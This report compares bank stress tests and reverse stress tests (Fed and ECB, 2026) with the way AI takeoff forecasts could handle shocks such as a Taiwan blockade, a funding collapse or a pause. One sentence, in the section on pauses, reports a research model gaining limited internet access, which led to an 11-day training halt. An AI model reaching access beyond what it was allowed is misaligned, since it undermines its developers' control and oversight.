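# Stress tests and reverse stress tests for AI takeoff forecasts, compared with shock probabilities

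## What takeoff models assume about interruptions

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts, or the speed at which this happens. Forecasters study it with quantitative takeoff models, which turn inputs such as research labour and compute (the processing power available for training AI models and running experiments) into dates and durations for AI milestones. One run might put the full automation of programming in 2031 and an AI far beyond any human expert three years later.

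Those dates depend on chips, money and people arriving roughly on schedule. A shock is a discrete event outside the model that changes its inputs, such as a blockade of Taiwan, a collapse in funding, or a pause that a government imposes on AI companies. A model's baseline is the path it gives when no shock occurs. Bank supervisors face a similar problem, and two of their methods apply here. A stress test calculates what a specified severe shock would do, without estimating how likely it is. In a reverse stress test, the analyst first names a failure, such as a milestone that slips by two years, and then searches for the shocks that would produce it. The more familiar alternative to both is to give every shock an annual probability.

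Whether to use stress tests or shock probabilities depends on how much forecasters know about the shock. A war over Taiwan is a fair example of deep uncertainty, in which analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the right model. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites one estimate that rival chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the dominant Taiwanese manufacturer, and a discussion in which world microprocessor production falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. A forecaster who cannot choose between those two, and has no firm idea of the chance of war, has little basis for multiplying the probability of war by the size of its effect.

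In this report, a stress test examines how a forecast of AI progress would change under a shock from the rest of the world. "AI stress test" can also mean a test of whether banks, labour markets or public finances would withstand rapid progress in AI, which is a different subject.

### How a takeoff model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, released its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model covers the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence in three stages, using the same formulas throughout.

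The first stage, coding, ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. To estimate when it will arrive, the forecasters started from time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and the forecasters extrapolated this trend and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjusted the trend down because inputs will not grow at today's rates forever, and up because AI speeds up research and because each doubling of the horizon may come more easily than the last.

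The second stage is about what the group calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Once coding is fast, a project can write experiments faster than it can run them, so compute becomes the bottleneck and choosing the right experiments matters more. The stage ends when an AI's research taste matches the top human researcher's, at which point human researchers are obsolete.

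From there, better AI chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI. The pace depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence, which the group defines as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final stage lasts months in some simulations, while in others self-improvement stalls until more compute arrives. In the median case, better taste alone, without added compute, does not produce an accelerating takeoff.

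METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) boils a similar mechanism down to two equations, and they show where the inputs go in:

S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1 − β)

f(t) = σ( v · [log(C·S) − log E] )

Here S is algorithmic efficiency, roughly how much capability a unit of compute buys, and S′ is its rate of increase. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra research comes from extra labour or compute, and β determines how quickly further gains get harder. The product C·S is effective compute. As it grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve (σ) and reaches one half when effective compute equals E. The parameter v sets how steep the curve is.

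The feedback comes from the term L/(1 − f), where L is human labour and f is the fraction of tasks automated. Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so as f rises, the same workforce is concentrated on fewer tasks. Each remaining task gets twice the original labour at 50 per cent automation, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. This speeds up research, which raises efficiency and so raises f further.

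Neither equation determines L. The modeller supplies L, human labour, as a series of values set in advance. The AI Futures Model also takes its compute and labour from such series, which Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, has called "somewhat rough". So a blockade affects the calculation only if somebody edits the series by hand. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, adds a feedback loop in which investment buys compute, compute automates work, automation raises economic growth, and growth pays for further investment. The model therefore calculates investment itself, though a modeller would presumably still have to add a war or a ban from outside.

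### Where interruptions go at present

The December post allows for a significant chance that growth in inputs will slow in the near future as the industry reaches limits in chip production, investment, recruiting and energy. This slowing would be gradual and would flatten the growth curve. A blockade would instead interrupt growth abruptly on a particular date, and growth might recover some years later. Assuming a lower growth rate does not reproduce that pattern very well.

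To account for uncertainty, the forecasters run the model many times with different parameter values and report the spread of dates. Late dates come from runs with unfavourable settings, such as slow doublings of the time horizon or a demanding requirement for the Automated Coder. Even a very wide spread reflects uncertainty about the technology and about trends in the inputs, not the possibility of a war.

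The forecasters adjust the simulation results by judgement, which gave them a chance to account for outside events. Eli Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and the possibility that training data will run short. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median about a year later, to 2030, partly out of general caution. Lifland's longer tail could allow for wars, but readers can't tell how much of it he meant for war and how much for mistakes in the model.

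For takeoff itself, Lifland adjusted the forecast in the other direction. He raised the probability that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. That may well be right for the baseline, but it also makes the adjusted forecast depend more on chip production, which a war over Taiwan would disrupt first.

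Two updates in 2026 moved the forecast dates. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030 (the starting points differ by some months from the December figures). The reasons were all technical. METR had revised its measurements, new AI models had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024, and both men had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years of human work to one.

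In August the group published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which added two more methods for forecasting when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts were slightly earlier than in April.

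The simplest version of the uplift method is a pure extrapolation, which gives a modeller little to change when simulating a shock. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the quantity (uplift − 1). That quantity must go from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The calculation has no term for compute, labour or money, so halving the world's chip supply would not change the date. The full model includes compute and labour, so a modeller can enter the loss there.

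In its August post, the AI Futures Project also said that its forecasts would from then on be "conditional on things going as fast as is technically feasible". This explicitly makes them baselines, in the terms used here. A median of 2029 under that condition means a 50% chance that the forecast event happens before 2029 if no person or event slows the work down. To get an unconditional date, a forecaster has to add a view about slowdowns.

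The condition is a little vague. The group's only example is the absence of government intervention to slow down AI, so it is less clear how the condition treats supply shocks. Suppose a blockade halves the supply of chips and companies advance as fast as they can with what they have left. On one reading, progress is still as fast as is technically feasible, and the forecast should already allow for the blockade. The more natural reading excludes the blockade, along with every other non-technical slowdown.

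### The complaint about war

The LessWrong post on Taiwan had made a very similar request before that clarification appeared. According to the post, when forecasters' scenarios include a war over Taiwan, AI usually causes it. In *AI 2027*, for example, China's leaders contemplate an invasion or a blockade only in response to the American lead in compute. Yet China might move against Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and might do so before either government takes advanced AI very seriously. The invasion would then be a shock in the strict sense, an event with causes outside the model and large effects on its inputs.

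The post accepts that it is reasonable to leave such events out of a model, but argues that forecasters should flag the omission clearly and ideally estimate how likely the events are. It also calls for forecasts made specifically for the case of a war, which would in effect be stress tests. Its example of an unflagged omission is the AI Futures Project, whose adjusted forecasts did not mention the possibility of a conflict.

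The criticism was fair in substance, and the situation was slightly worse than the critic described. The AI Futures Project later said that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but that the forecasters had not thought much about the matter and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. A reader who checked the supplement to see whether the forecasts accounted for war could therefore have been misled. The group has since edited the supplement to match the new condition.

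So the complaint is partly out of date for this group, which now flags interruptions in general, though it does not name war. It still does not estimate how likely interruptions are, because it considers a forecast of unimpeded progress more informative than one that tries to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. That position is respectable, since a conditional forecast separates a technical question from a geopolitical one, and expertise in machine learning does not qualify anyone to predict what Beijing will do. The drawback is that readers tend to remember the year and forget the condition.

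Kokotajlo objected to the post when it appeared, but on another point. It originally said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* expected takeoff in the 2030s. He called this misleading, and the author corrected it to say that some of them have median dates for superintelligence in the 2030s. The correction matters because the chance of an unrelated war before takeoff grows with the number of years before takeoff. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* advises anyone confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030 to give the worry less weight. The earlier median dates forecast in 2026 also weaken the worry, but only slightly, because a median of mid 2028 for the Automated Coder still leaves half the probability after that date, and all of takeoff would still follow.

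### Three treatments, and what exists of each

A forecaster who takes shocks seriously has three options. The simplest is to leave shocks out of the forecast and say so, as the AI Futures Project now does. The forecast is then clearly defined as conditional on no shock, but if one occurs, the predicted date can no longer be judged right or wrong.

Another approach is to assign each shock a rate, an assumed probability per year that it begins, and combine the results into one distribution of dates. This gives a single forecast of timing, which is what most readers want. However, it requires rates that deep uncertainty puts in doubt, and readers cannot see from the combined distribution how those rates affected it.

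The remaining option is a stress test, in which the forecaster keeps the baseline, imposes a stated shock on the inputs and reports how far the milestones move, without saying how likely the shock is. The forecaster can instead run a reverse stress test, which starts from a given change in the milestones and finds what shock would cause it.

There is little published work on forward stress tests. The closest is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which links growth in the time horizon to growth in compute, so that a slowdown in compute also slows the time horizon. The paper tests this link on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and finds that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, with the same relationship in both families. It then combines OpenAI's compute spending from 2018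 to 2025 with the company's own forecasts and calculates the delay that a slowdown would cause. A stress test could use the same method, but the paper's scenario is milder than a supervisor would choose, because compute growth tapers off and the supply is never cut.

The August version of the AI Futures Project's takeoff model explicitly simulates the training run of the leading AI model, a change that grew out of the project's policy scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The project says this makes it possible to predict the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A government compute cap is a shock by the definition above, so the takeoff model can now take at least one kind of shock as an input.

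No published study appears to have run a reverse stress test on a takeoff model, by fixing a failure in advance and searching for the shocks that would cause it, as supervisors ask banks to do. It is hard to be sure that no such study exists, and a company or a ministry may have done the exercise privately. A model is already available for such a test, since the AI Futures Model runs on a public website where anyone can change a parameter and see how the forecast dates change.

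## How bank supervisors run the two kinds of test

Bank supervisors have relied on stress tests since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and in 2026 they ran a large test of each kind. In its stress test, the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) put 32 banks through one hypothetical recession and calculated how much capital they would have left. In its reverse stress test, the European Central Bank (ECB) told 110 banks how much capital they were to lose, and each bank had to work out what could cause such a loss. Neither test required anyone to say how likely its scenarios were, so a forecaster of AI takeoff could borrow either procedure.

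### The capital ratio

Both supervisors measured the damage by its effect on a bank's capital, which is the money shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. A bank funds its loans and investments with capital and borrowed money, including customers' deposits. Losses reduce the capital first, and depositors and other lenders lose money only once it is gone, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses.

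The usual measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, or CET1 ratio:

CET1 ratio = common equity tier 1 capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Common equity tier 1 is the capital that absorbs losses most reliably, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits. To get risk-weighted assets, the bank adds up everything it owns but counts the safer assets at less than their full value. A loan to a company typically counts in full, while a US government bond counts as zero.

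An imaginary bank with €13 billion of this capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 13 per cent. If it loses €3 billion, the ratio falls to 10 per cent, a drop of 3 percentage points, or 300 basis points. According to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, the 32 banks in the American test together had about $12.6 trillion of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2025 and a ratio of 12.8 per cent, which works out at roughly $1.6 trillion of capital.

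### The Fed's scenario

The American test began as an emergency measure in early 2009, when nobody was sure which of the country's largest banks were solvent. The Fed and other supervisors tested 19 of them against a recession worse than most forecasters expected. They published the results bank by bank that May and told ten of the banks to raise about $75 billion of new capital in total. Congress made the test annual in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The tested banks' capital ratios have more than doubled since 2009, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Regulators also tightened the ordinary capital rules in the same period, so the increase isn't due to the tests alone.

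Each test starts with a scenario that is the same for every bank. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes it with quarterly values for 28 variables. In the scenario, investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks. Share prices fall 58 per cent in three quarters, companies have to pay much more to borrow, households spend less, and employers cut jobs and investment. Unemployment rises from 4.5 per cent to a peak of 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall by 30 per cent, commercial property prices by 39 per cent and real GDP by 4.6 per cent. The euro area, Britain and Japan also go into recession.

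For ten banks with large trading or custody businesses, the test also includes a sudden shock to market prices, the default of their largest trading partner, or both, depending on the bank.

The Fed also publishes a baseline, which stays close to the average of private forecasts and in which unemployment never rises above 4.6 per cent. The Fed repeatedly says that neither path is its own forecast. It chose the severe one to find out how banks would cope, and the choice does not imply any view on whether a recession is coming.

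### From the scenario to the capital ratio

The Federal Reserve then calculates the profits and losses each bank would have in the recession. It runs the scenario through its own models, along with detailed data that the banks report on their loans, securities and earnings (Federal Reserve, 2026). The largest banks must also run their own tests periodically, but the official result comes from the Fed's calculation, so a bank cannot improve it by assuming that its customers are unusually reliable.

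The models estimate losses separately for each type of loan. Credit cards have the worst losses in the 2026 test, at 17.1 per cent of balances, or $203 billion. The banks lose only 1.5 per cent on ordinary home mortgages, even though house prices fall by almost a third. Total losses, including those on company loans, property loans, securities and trading, reach $708 billion over nine quarters.

Banks still earn money in a recession. In the models, their revenue after expenses is $719 billion over the same nine quarters. The Fed then subtracts the losses and some additions to reserves, which leaves pre-tax income of $1.2 billion, almost nothing for 32 of the country's largest banks.

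The banks roughly break even over the scenario, but their capital falls partway through. Their combined CET1 ratio drops from 12.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent in the fourth quarter and is back at 12.7 per cent by the end, so losses must exceed revenue early on and fall below it later. If the Fed looked only at the last quarter, it would see a fall of just a tenth of a percentage point. It uses the low point instead, because a bank that runs out of capital in the first year would not survive to earn it back in the second.

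All 32 banks stayed above the legal minimum of 4.5 per cent, but their ratios differed widely. First Citizens fell from 11.2 to 6.7 per cent, the lowest ratio of any bank in the test. Charles Schwab, which is mainly a broker, never dropped below its starting ratio of 30.4 per cent. Seventeen of the banks made a loss before tax.

The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the overall fall of 1.6 points was smaller than in recent years, but its explanation gives some reason for caution, and banks have passed official stress tests before and failed soon afterwards. A large part of the improvement came from net interest income, the difference between the interest that banks earn and the interest they pay. The Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* put the total contribution of net interest income at half a percentage point. This income was higher partly because interest rates stay higher in the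 2026 scenario than in the previous one, and partly because banks had a good 2025 and the Fed's current models project higher income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. Lending profits in a good year are fairly weak evidence about lending profits in a slump, and making the recession more severe would not correct the models' assumption.

### Choosing the severity without a probability

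Anyone who runs a stress test has to decide how bad the shock should be. The Fed follows written guides that link the size of each shock to past recessions and current conditions, because it has no probabilities that would let it simply pick the recession that comes once in 50 years.

Under the rule in the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026), unemployment in a stress test rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, or to 10 per cent, whichever is higher. Unemployment was 4.5 per cent at the end of 2025, so a 5-point rise would have taken it only to 9.5 per cent, and the Fed used 10. The ratio of house prices to disposable income falls by at least a quarter, or by enough to reach its low after the 2007–2009 crisis.

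The guide for share prices, which was still a proposal when the Fed used it, is close to a formula. If prices have risen over the past year, the fall in the scenario is 50 per cent plus half of that rise, capped at 10 extra points. American shares rose 16 per cent during 2025, so the fall is 50 + 8 = 58 per cent. If they had dropped 16 per cent, the fall in the scenario would have been 42 per cent.

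Where a guide gives only a range, the Fed generally chose a value near the upper third. The range for commercial property prices, for instance, is a fall of 30 to 45 per cent, and the Fed chose 39. Once the path of unemployment is fixed, a small economic model calculates GDP, inflation and short-term interest rates. This keeps the numbers roughly consistent, so the scenario does not combine mass unemployment with a boom in output.

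Under these rules the shocks tend to be larger in good times. With unemployment at 4.5 per cent, the scenario adds 5.5 percentage points, but if unemployment were already at 8 per cent, it would add between 3 and 5. The Fed does this because otherwise the test might require banks to hold more capital just when the economy was weakest, and they could respond by lending less.

*Final notice adopting the final 2026 stress test scenarios*, a memo by the Fed's staff (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2026), summarises the views of two groups of critics who objected to the 2026 scenario for opposite reasons. One critic thought the scenario too severe and its combination of shocks unlike any real crisis. This objection has some merit, since American share prices fell by 48 per cent in the 2007–2009 crisis and by 46 per cent in the recessions of 1973 and 2001, and the 2026 scenario goes well beyond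 that. The Fed answered that no two recessions have been the same and that a test should allow for events without a precedent. This is a good answer, because the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, and it would be surprising if the worst possible one were among them.

The other critic feared that publishing scenarios for comment would make them repetitive and tie them to history, so the test would miss dangers nobody had thought of. This objection is harder to answer, because guides that the Fed derived from recessions will produce another recession scenario every year and not a blockade of Taiwan, however many banks are exposed to one.

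The Fed doesn't need a probability to run the test, although the guides arguably imply one. Unemployment has reached 10 per cent in three of those dozen or so recessions, so anyone can roughly estimate how often it happens, but the test would run the same way if that estimate were wrong. A forecaster of AI takeoff can also fix a rule for severity before seeing the results. Basing that rule on history is harder, because there is no series of past collapses in the supply of AI chips.

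### From the result to required capital

In most years the result has direct consequences for each bank. As the Federal Reserve explains, it determines the stress capital buffer, an amount of capital that the bank must hold on top of the 4.5 per cent minimum:

stress capital buffer = starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends

The dividends count toward the buffer as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, and the buffer must be at least 2.5 per cent. First Citizens lost 4.5 percentage points in the 2026 test, so on that result it would need a buffer of 4.5 per cent plus its dividends, and a total ratio of at least 9 per cent. The largest banks must add further surcharges. According to the Associated Press' *All 32 of the nation’s biggest banks* (2026), a bank that does badly may face higher requirements that limit its dividends and share buybacks.

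The 2026 test was an exception because its results did not change any bank's required capital. In February the Fed decided to leave the existing buffers in place until 2027 because it was still collecting public comments on its models.

On 30 September the Fed's Board approved the new rules by six votes to one (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now invite comments on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in required capital, according to TNOnline's Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the rules, said they would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility.

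The disagreement is partly about what the test is for. When a test determines how much capital a bank must hold, the bank can reasonably want to know roughly what next year's test will contain, so that it can plan its lending more easily. But a predictable test is less useful for finding weaknesses that banks have overlooked.

### The origin of reverse stress tests

Reverse stress tests also came out of the 2008 financial crisis. Before then, banks mostly wrote their own scenarios, and managers had little reason to write one in which their bank collapsed. Many of the scenarios were far milder than the crisis.

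In May 2009 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published new principles for stress testing. Among other things, it told banks to look for scenarios that could threaten their survival. Britain's Financial Services Authority had proposed a similar requirement in December 2008, and made it a rule a year later. A British bank had to start from the failure of its own business and then identify the events that could cause it. A bank could fail in this sense well before its capital ran out, for instance if other banks lost confidence in it and stopped lending to it.

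A reverse stress test starts by assuming that the bank has failed, and the manager has to explain how that happened. This makes bad news more difficult to avoid than in an ordinary stress test, where a manager writing the scenario can stop at a mild recession and report that the bank survives.

### The ECB's 2026 test

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and in 2026 it had 110 of them run a reverse test on geopolitical risk. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes the method and results. The banks ran the test with their own models, as part of the capital self-assessment they must produce every year.

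The ECB fixed the outcome first, requiring each bank to find a scenario that would reduce its CET1 ratio by at least 300 basis points (3 percentage points). It based this figure on the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. In years when an EU country's banking sector lost capital, the median loss was about 225 to 250 basis points, so the required fall is somewhat larger than in a typical crisis year. About a fifth of the banks chose a target above the minimum.

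The ECB's starting point is milder than the British one. The imaginary bank with a ratio of 13 per cent would still have 10 per cent after losing 3 points and would still be in business. The ECB wanted a loss on the scale of a real crisis, which for most of these banks falls well short of collapse. The 300 basis points are not comparable with the Fed's result of 160, because the ECB chose its number in advance and the Fed calculated one.

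Each bank then wrote its own scenario. The ECB wanted the scenario that was most relevant and damaging for that bank, even if others were more likely. Formal methods exist for finding the most likely scenario that would cause a given loss, but the banks did not have to use them. As a result, the number of banks that chose an event is weak evidence of its probability. About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. That share reflects how many banks such a conflict would hurt, and perhaps what was in the news when they wrote their scenarios.

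The banks next had to explain how the event would affect their finances. The ECB gave them three channels. The first is financial markets, where frightened investors sell risky assets. The second is the real economy, where trade and the supply of raw materials break down and customers can no longer repay their loans. The third is safety and security, which covers physical damage, armed conflict and cyberattacks. A war over Taiwan could act through all three at once if share prices crashed, factories closed for lack of chips and hackers attacked the payment system.

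The banks could not assume any government help beyond what was already approved, but they could assume that central banks would change interest rates. The ECB's reason was that a prudent bank should not count on an extraordinary rescue. The rule also has a practical advantage, because almost any shock would become harmless if a bank could assume a large enough rescue. Governments have stepped in during most recent crises, so the rule probably makes the scenarios worse than reality would be.

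### How a bank works backwards

Working backwards mostly means running an ordinary forward calculation several times, with larger or smaller shocks, until the answer matches the target. In a simple case one can solve for the shock directly. The following figures are invented. The imaginary bank has to lose €3 billion, and over the period it would earn €1 billion before any losses on loans. Ignoring tax, its loan losses must come to €4 billion. If the bank's model adds €0.8 billion of loan losses for every percentage point that GDP falls, then

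required fall in GDP = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 per cent

If the model instead adds only €0.4 billion for each point, the required fall is 10 per cent, twice as large. This difference comes only from the model's sensitivity to GDP, and the bank's loans may be the same in both cases.

One of the ECB's main findings was that the size of the shock needed to lose the same 3 points varied widely across the 110 banks. A bank that can reach the target only with an implausibly large shock may be very safe, or its model may respond too little to bad news and so underestimate the bank's risks. The test result looks the same either way, so supervisors have to examine the model to find out which explanation is right.

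Takeoff models could have the same problem. The simplest forecast from coding uplift has no term for compute, so no loss of chips could delay its predicted takeoff by two years. This doesn't show that AI progress can do without chips.

### What the ECB found

The most common triggers in the banks' scenarios were military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions, a loss of economic confidence, political instability and cyberattacks. Besides the Middle East, many banks wrote about an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tensions over Taiwan. Some scenarios were ordinary recessions, while others combined recession with high inflation. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others.

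These differences changed where the losses came from. Bad loans were a frequent cause, but in scenarios with falling interest rates, lower interest income also caused much of the loss. Military conflict was especially bad for loans to farms, hotels and restaurants, while cyberattacks did more harm to manufacturing and transport. A single scenario for all banks, as in the American test, would have shown only one of these patterns. The results support the ECB's conclusion that banks should consider several scenarios.

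The ECB judged that most banks connected their stories to their losses sensibly, but that some did not. Some calculations had no clear connection to the parts of the bank most exposed to the event. Some models responded far too strongly or too weakly to changes in the economy, and in a few, loan losses fell when they should have grown. Errors like these are easy to make in a reverse test because the bank knows the answer it has to reach, and once the total comes to 3 points, it is under little pressure to check how it got there.

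Several banks also focused on the capital target and neglected other parts of their scenarios. In a crisis, a bank that is short of capital also tends to run short of liquidity, meaning cash or assets that it can quickly turn into cash when depositors want their money back. Yet several banks lost 3 points of capital in their scenarios while their liquidity barely changed. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's liquid assets with the cash it might have to pay out over 30 days of stress. The median bank's ratio fell only from 186 to 163 per cent, far above the required 100. Some banks also assumed that their lending would keep growing through the crisis, which the ECB considered too optimistic.

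Finally, the ECB looked at how the banks would respond. Their plans would recover a good part of the lost capital. Each plan seems reasonable on its own, but many rely on the same actions. Fifty-nine per cent of the banks would suspend or cut dividends, 50 per cent would reduce or stop new business, 47 per cent would tighten their lending standards, and 40 per cent would sell loans or other assets. If 40 per cent of the large banks in the euro area try to sell assets in the same month, there may be few buyers, and prices will fall. If half of them stop taking on new business, the recession will presumably get worse and add to the banks' losses. A further 22 per cent planned to issue new shares, but investors rarely want to buy bank shares during a banking crisis.

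The same reasoning applies outside banking. An AI company might plan to rent computing capacity elsewhere if a blockade cut off its supply of chips. The plan works if the company is the only one to lose its supply, but in a blockade its rivals would be bidding for the same capacity.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because the ECB reported the banks' scenarios without naming the banks, whereas the Fed publishes a result for each one. The consequences were also milder than in a normal American test. Supervisors will discuss the weaknesses with each bank, and serious ones could affect its capital requirements through the ECB's regular review of how well the bank is run. The 300 basis points could not lead to a higher requirement, because every bank had to reach them.

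The two exercises have the same five parts, but the Fed set the scenario and calculated the outcome, while the ECB set the outcome and had the banks supply the scenario that would produce it.

| Part | Forward test (Fed, 2026) | Reverse test (ECB, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The lowest CET1 ratio during the scenario, which the Fed calculates at the end | A fall in the CET1 ratio, which the ECB sets at the start |
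| Threshold | The legal minimum of 4.5 per cent, plus each bank's buffers | A loss of at least 3 percentage points, somewhat more than in a typical past crisis |
| Scenario | One global recession for all 32 banks; written guides help the Fed choose its severity | A geopolitical scenario that each of the 110 banks writes for itself, choosing the most relevant one |
| Transmission | The Fed's models, using data from the banks | Each bank's own models, through financial markets, the real economy, and safety and security |
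| Response | Normally a new stress capital buffer for each bank, though not in 2026 | Rescue plans from the banks, without new government support, and follow-up by supervisors |

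## Running a shock through a takeoff model

A forward stress test of an AI forecast has six steps. The forecaster chooses an outcome, writes the shock as an event with a date, translates the event into changes in the model's inputs, decides what companies and governments may do in response, runs the model, and reports how far the outcome has moved from the baseline. The translation is the hardest step because there is little data to base it on. The Fed can use decades of loan records to estimate how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, but forecasters have no similar records of how a year without new chips affects a leading AI company, because none has yet gone through one.

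### The outcome

The outcome in this example is the date when AI reaches a given time horizon, and the inputs are illustrative. AI starts with a horizon of 16 hours, and the milestone is 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work and roughly what Kokotajlo now thinks an Automated Coder would need. That is a 125-fold increase, or almost exactly seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the baseline time to the milestone, T, is 28 months, or 2.3 years.

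The length of takeoff needs its own test, because a shock can delay the start of takeoff and still make takeoff shorter, for instance if chips accumulate during the delay.

### The shock as a dated event

"A war over Taiwan" is too vague to run through a model. The forecaster needs a start date, a severity, a duration and some idea of the recovery.

Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates how severe a Taiwan shock would be. Losing access to the island's factories would cut the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips (which do the calculating) by 62 per cent, and of less advanced ones by 31 per cent. In the blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics falls by 60 per cent. In the war scenario, which adds export controls and disrupted shipping, it falls by 75 per cent outside China, and world GDP is 9.6 per cent lower after a year. The economists thought a war could plausibly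 last a few months but modelled a full year, partly for simplicity.

The 62 per cent figure covers all advanced logic chips, most of which are not used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production in 2025. In a shortage they could outbid phone makers for the remaining chips, so the loss might hardly reduce the supply of AI chips.

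An AI chip joins a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one unit, and the same four companies used over 90 per cent of the world's capacity for this advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, TSMC controls essentially all of that capacity. Even chips made in the United States have to go to Taiwan for packaging, as The Straits Times commentary *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* notes. If that is still true when a blockade begins, the supply of new AI chips outside China could fall by nearly 100 per cent. A stress test for AI should therefore base its severity on packaging, and 62 per cent is probably too mild.

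Packaging capacity already limits AI chip production in peacetime. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth* (2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that Google cut its 2026 production target for its own AI chips from about 4 million to 3 million because it could not get enough packaging capacity.

The duration depends on how fast other countries could replace Taiwan's output. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, reports that current projects should raise American chip capacity by roughly 50 per cent by 2030, but the country would still make only about 10 per cent of the world's chips. The estimate that rival chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC also suggests that one year is rather short, at least if fighting damages the factories.

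Two interruptions in 2026 are useful for writing less extreme shocks. Iran effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, which matters for chips because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and the Gulf is a large source of helium, which chip factories use for cooling. In July Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry answered that its chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Neither side is neutral, and a forecaster testing this shock has to guess how much chip production would be lost.

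A memory shortage had a more visible effect. TechSpot's *Tsmc articles* reports that $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors sat at TSMC because there wasn't enough memory to assemble the phones. The memory suppliers, Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung, also make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. The phone shortage shows that one scarce part can hold up all the others, though not how many AI chips were lost. A chip shock should therefore specify the supply of the scarcest part rather than the average across parts.

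For a funding collapse, a forecaster can start from *Scenario Analysis* (2026) by the index company MSCI. In its scenario, the big American cloud companies spend less on AI than investors had hoped, and share prices fall by 13 per cent worldwide and by 52 per cent in South Korea. Like the Fed, MSCI gives no probability for its scenario. It also calculates only the effect on investors' portfolios. To run the shock through a takeoff model, the forecaster has to estimate how much less compute AI companies would buy.

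Pauses vary most in length. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its research models gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. An imposed pause could last much longer than this voluntary one. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China halt frontier development from 2035 to 2040.

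### From missing chips to slower compute growth

A takeoff model takes as input the compute a company has, while a blockade changes how many new chips the company gets. The chips already in its data centres keep running.

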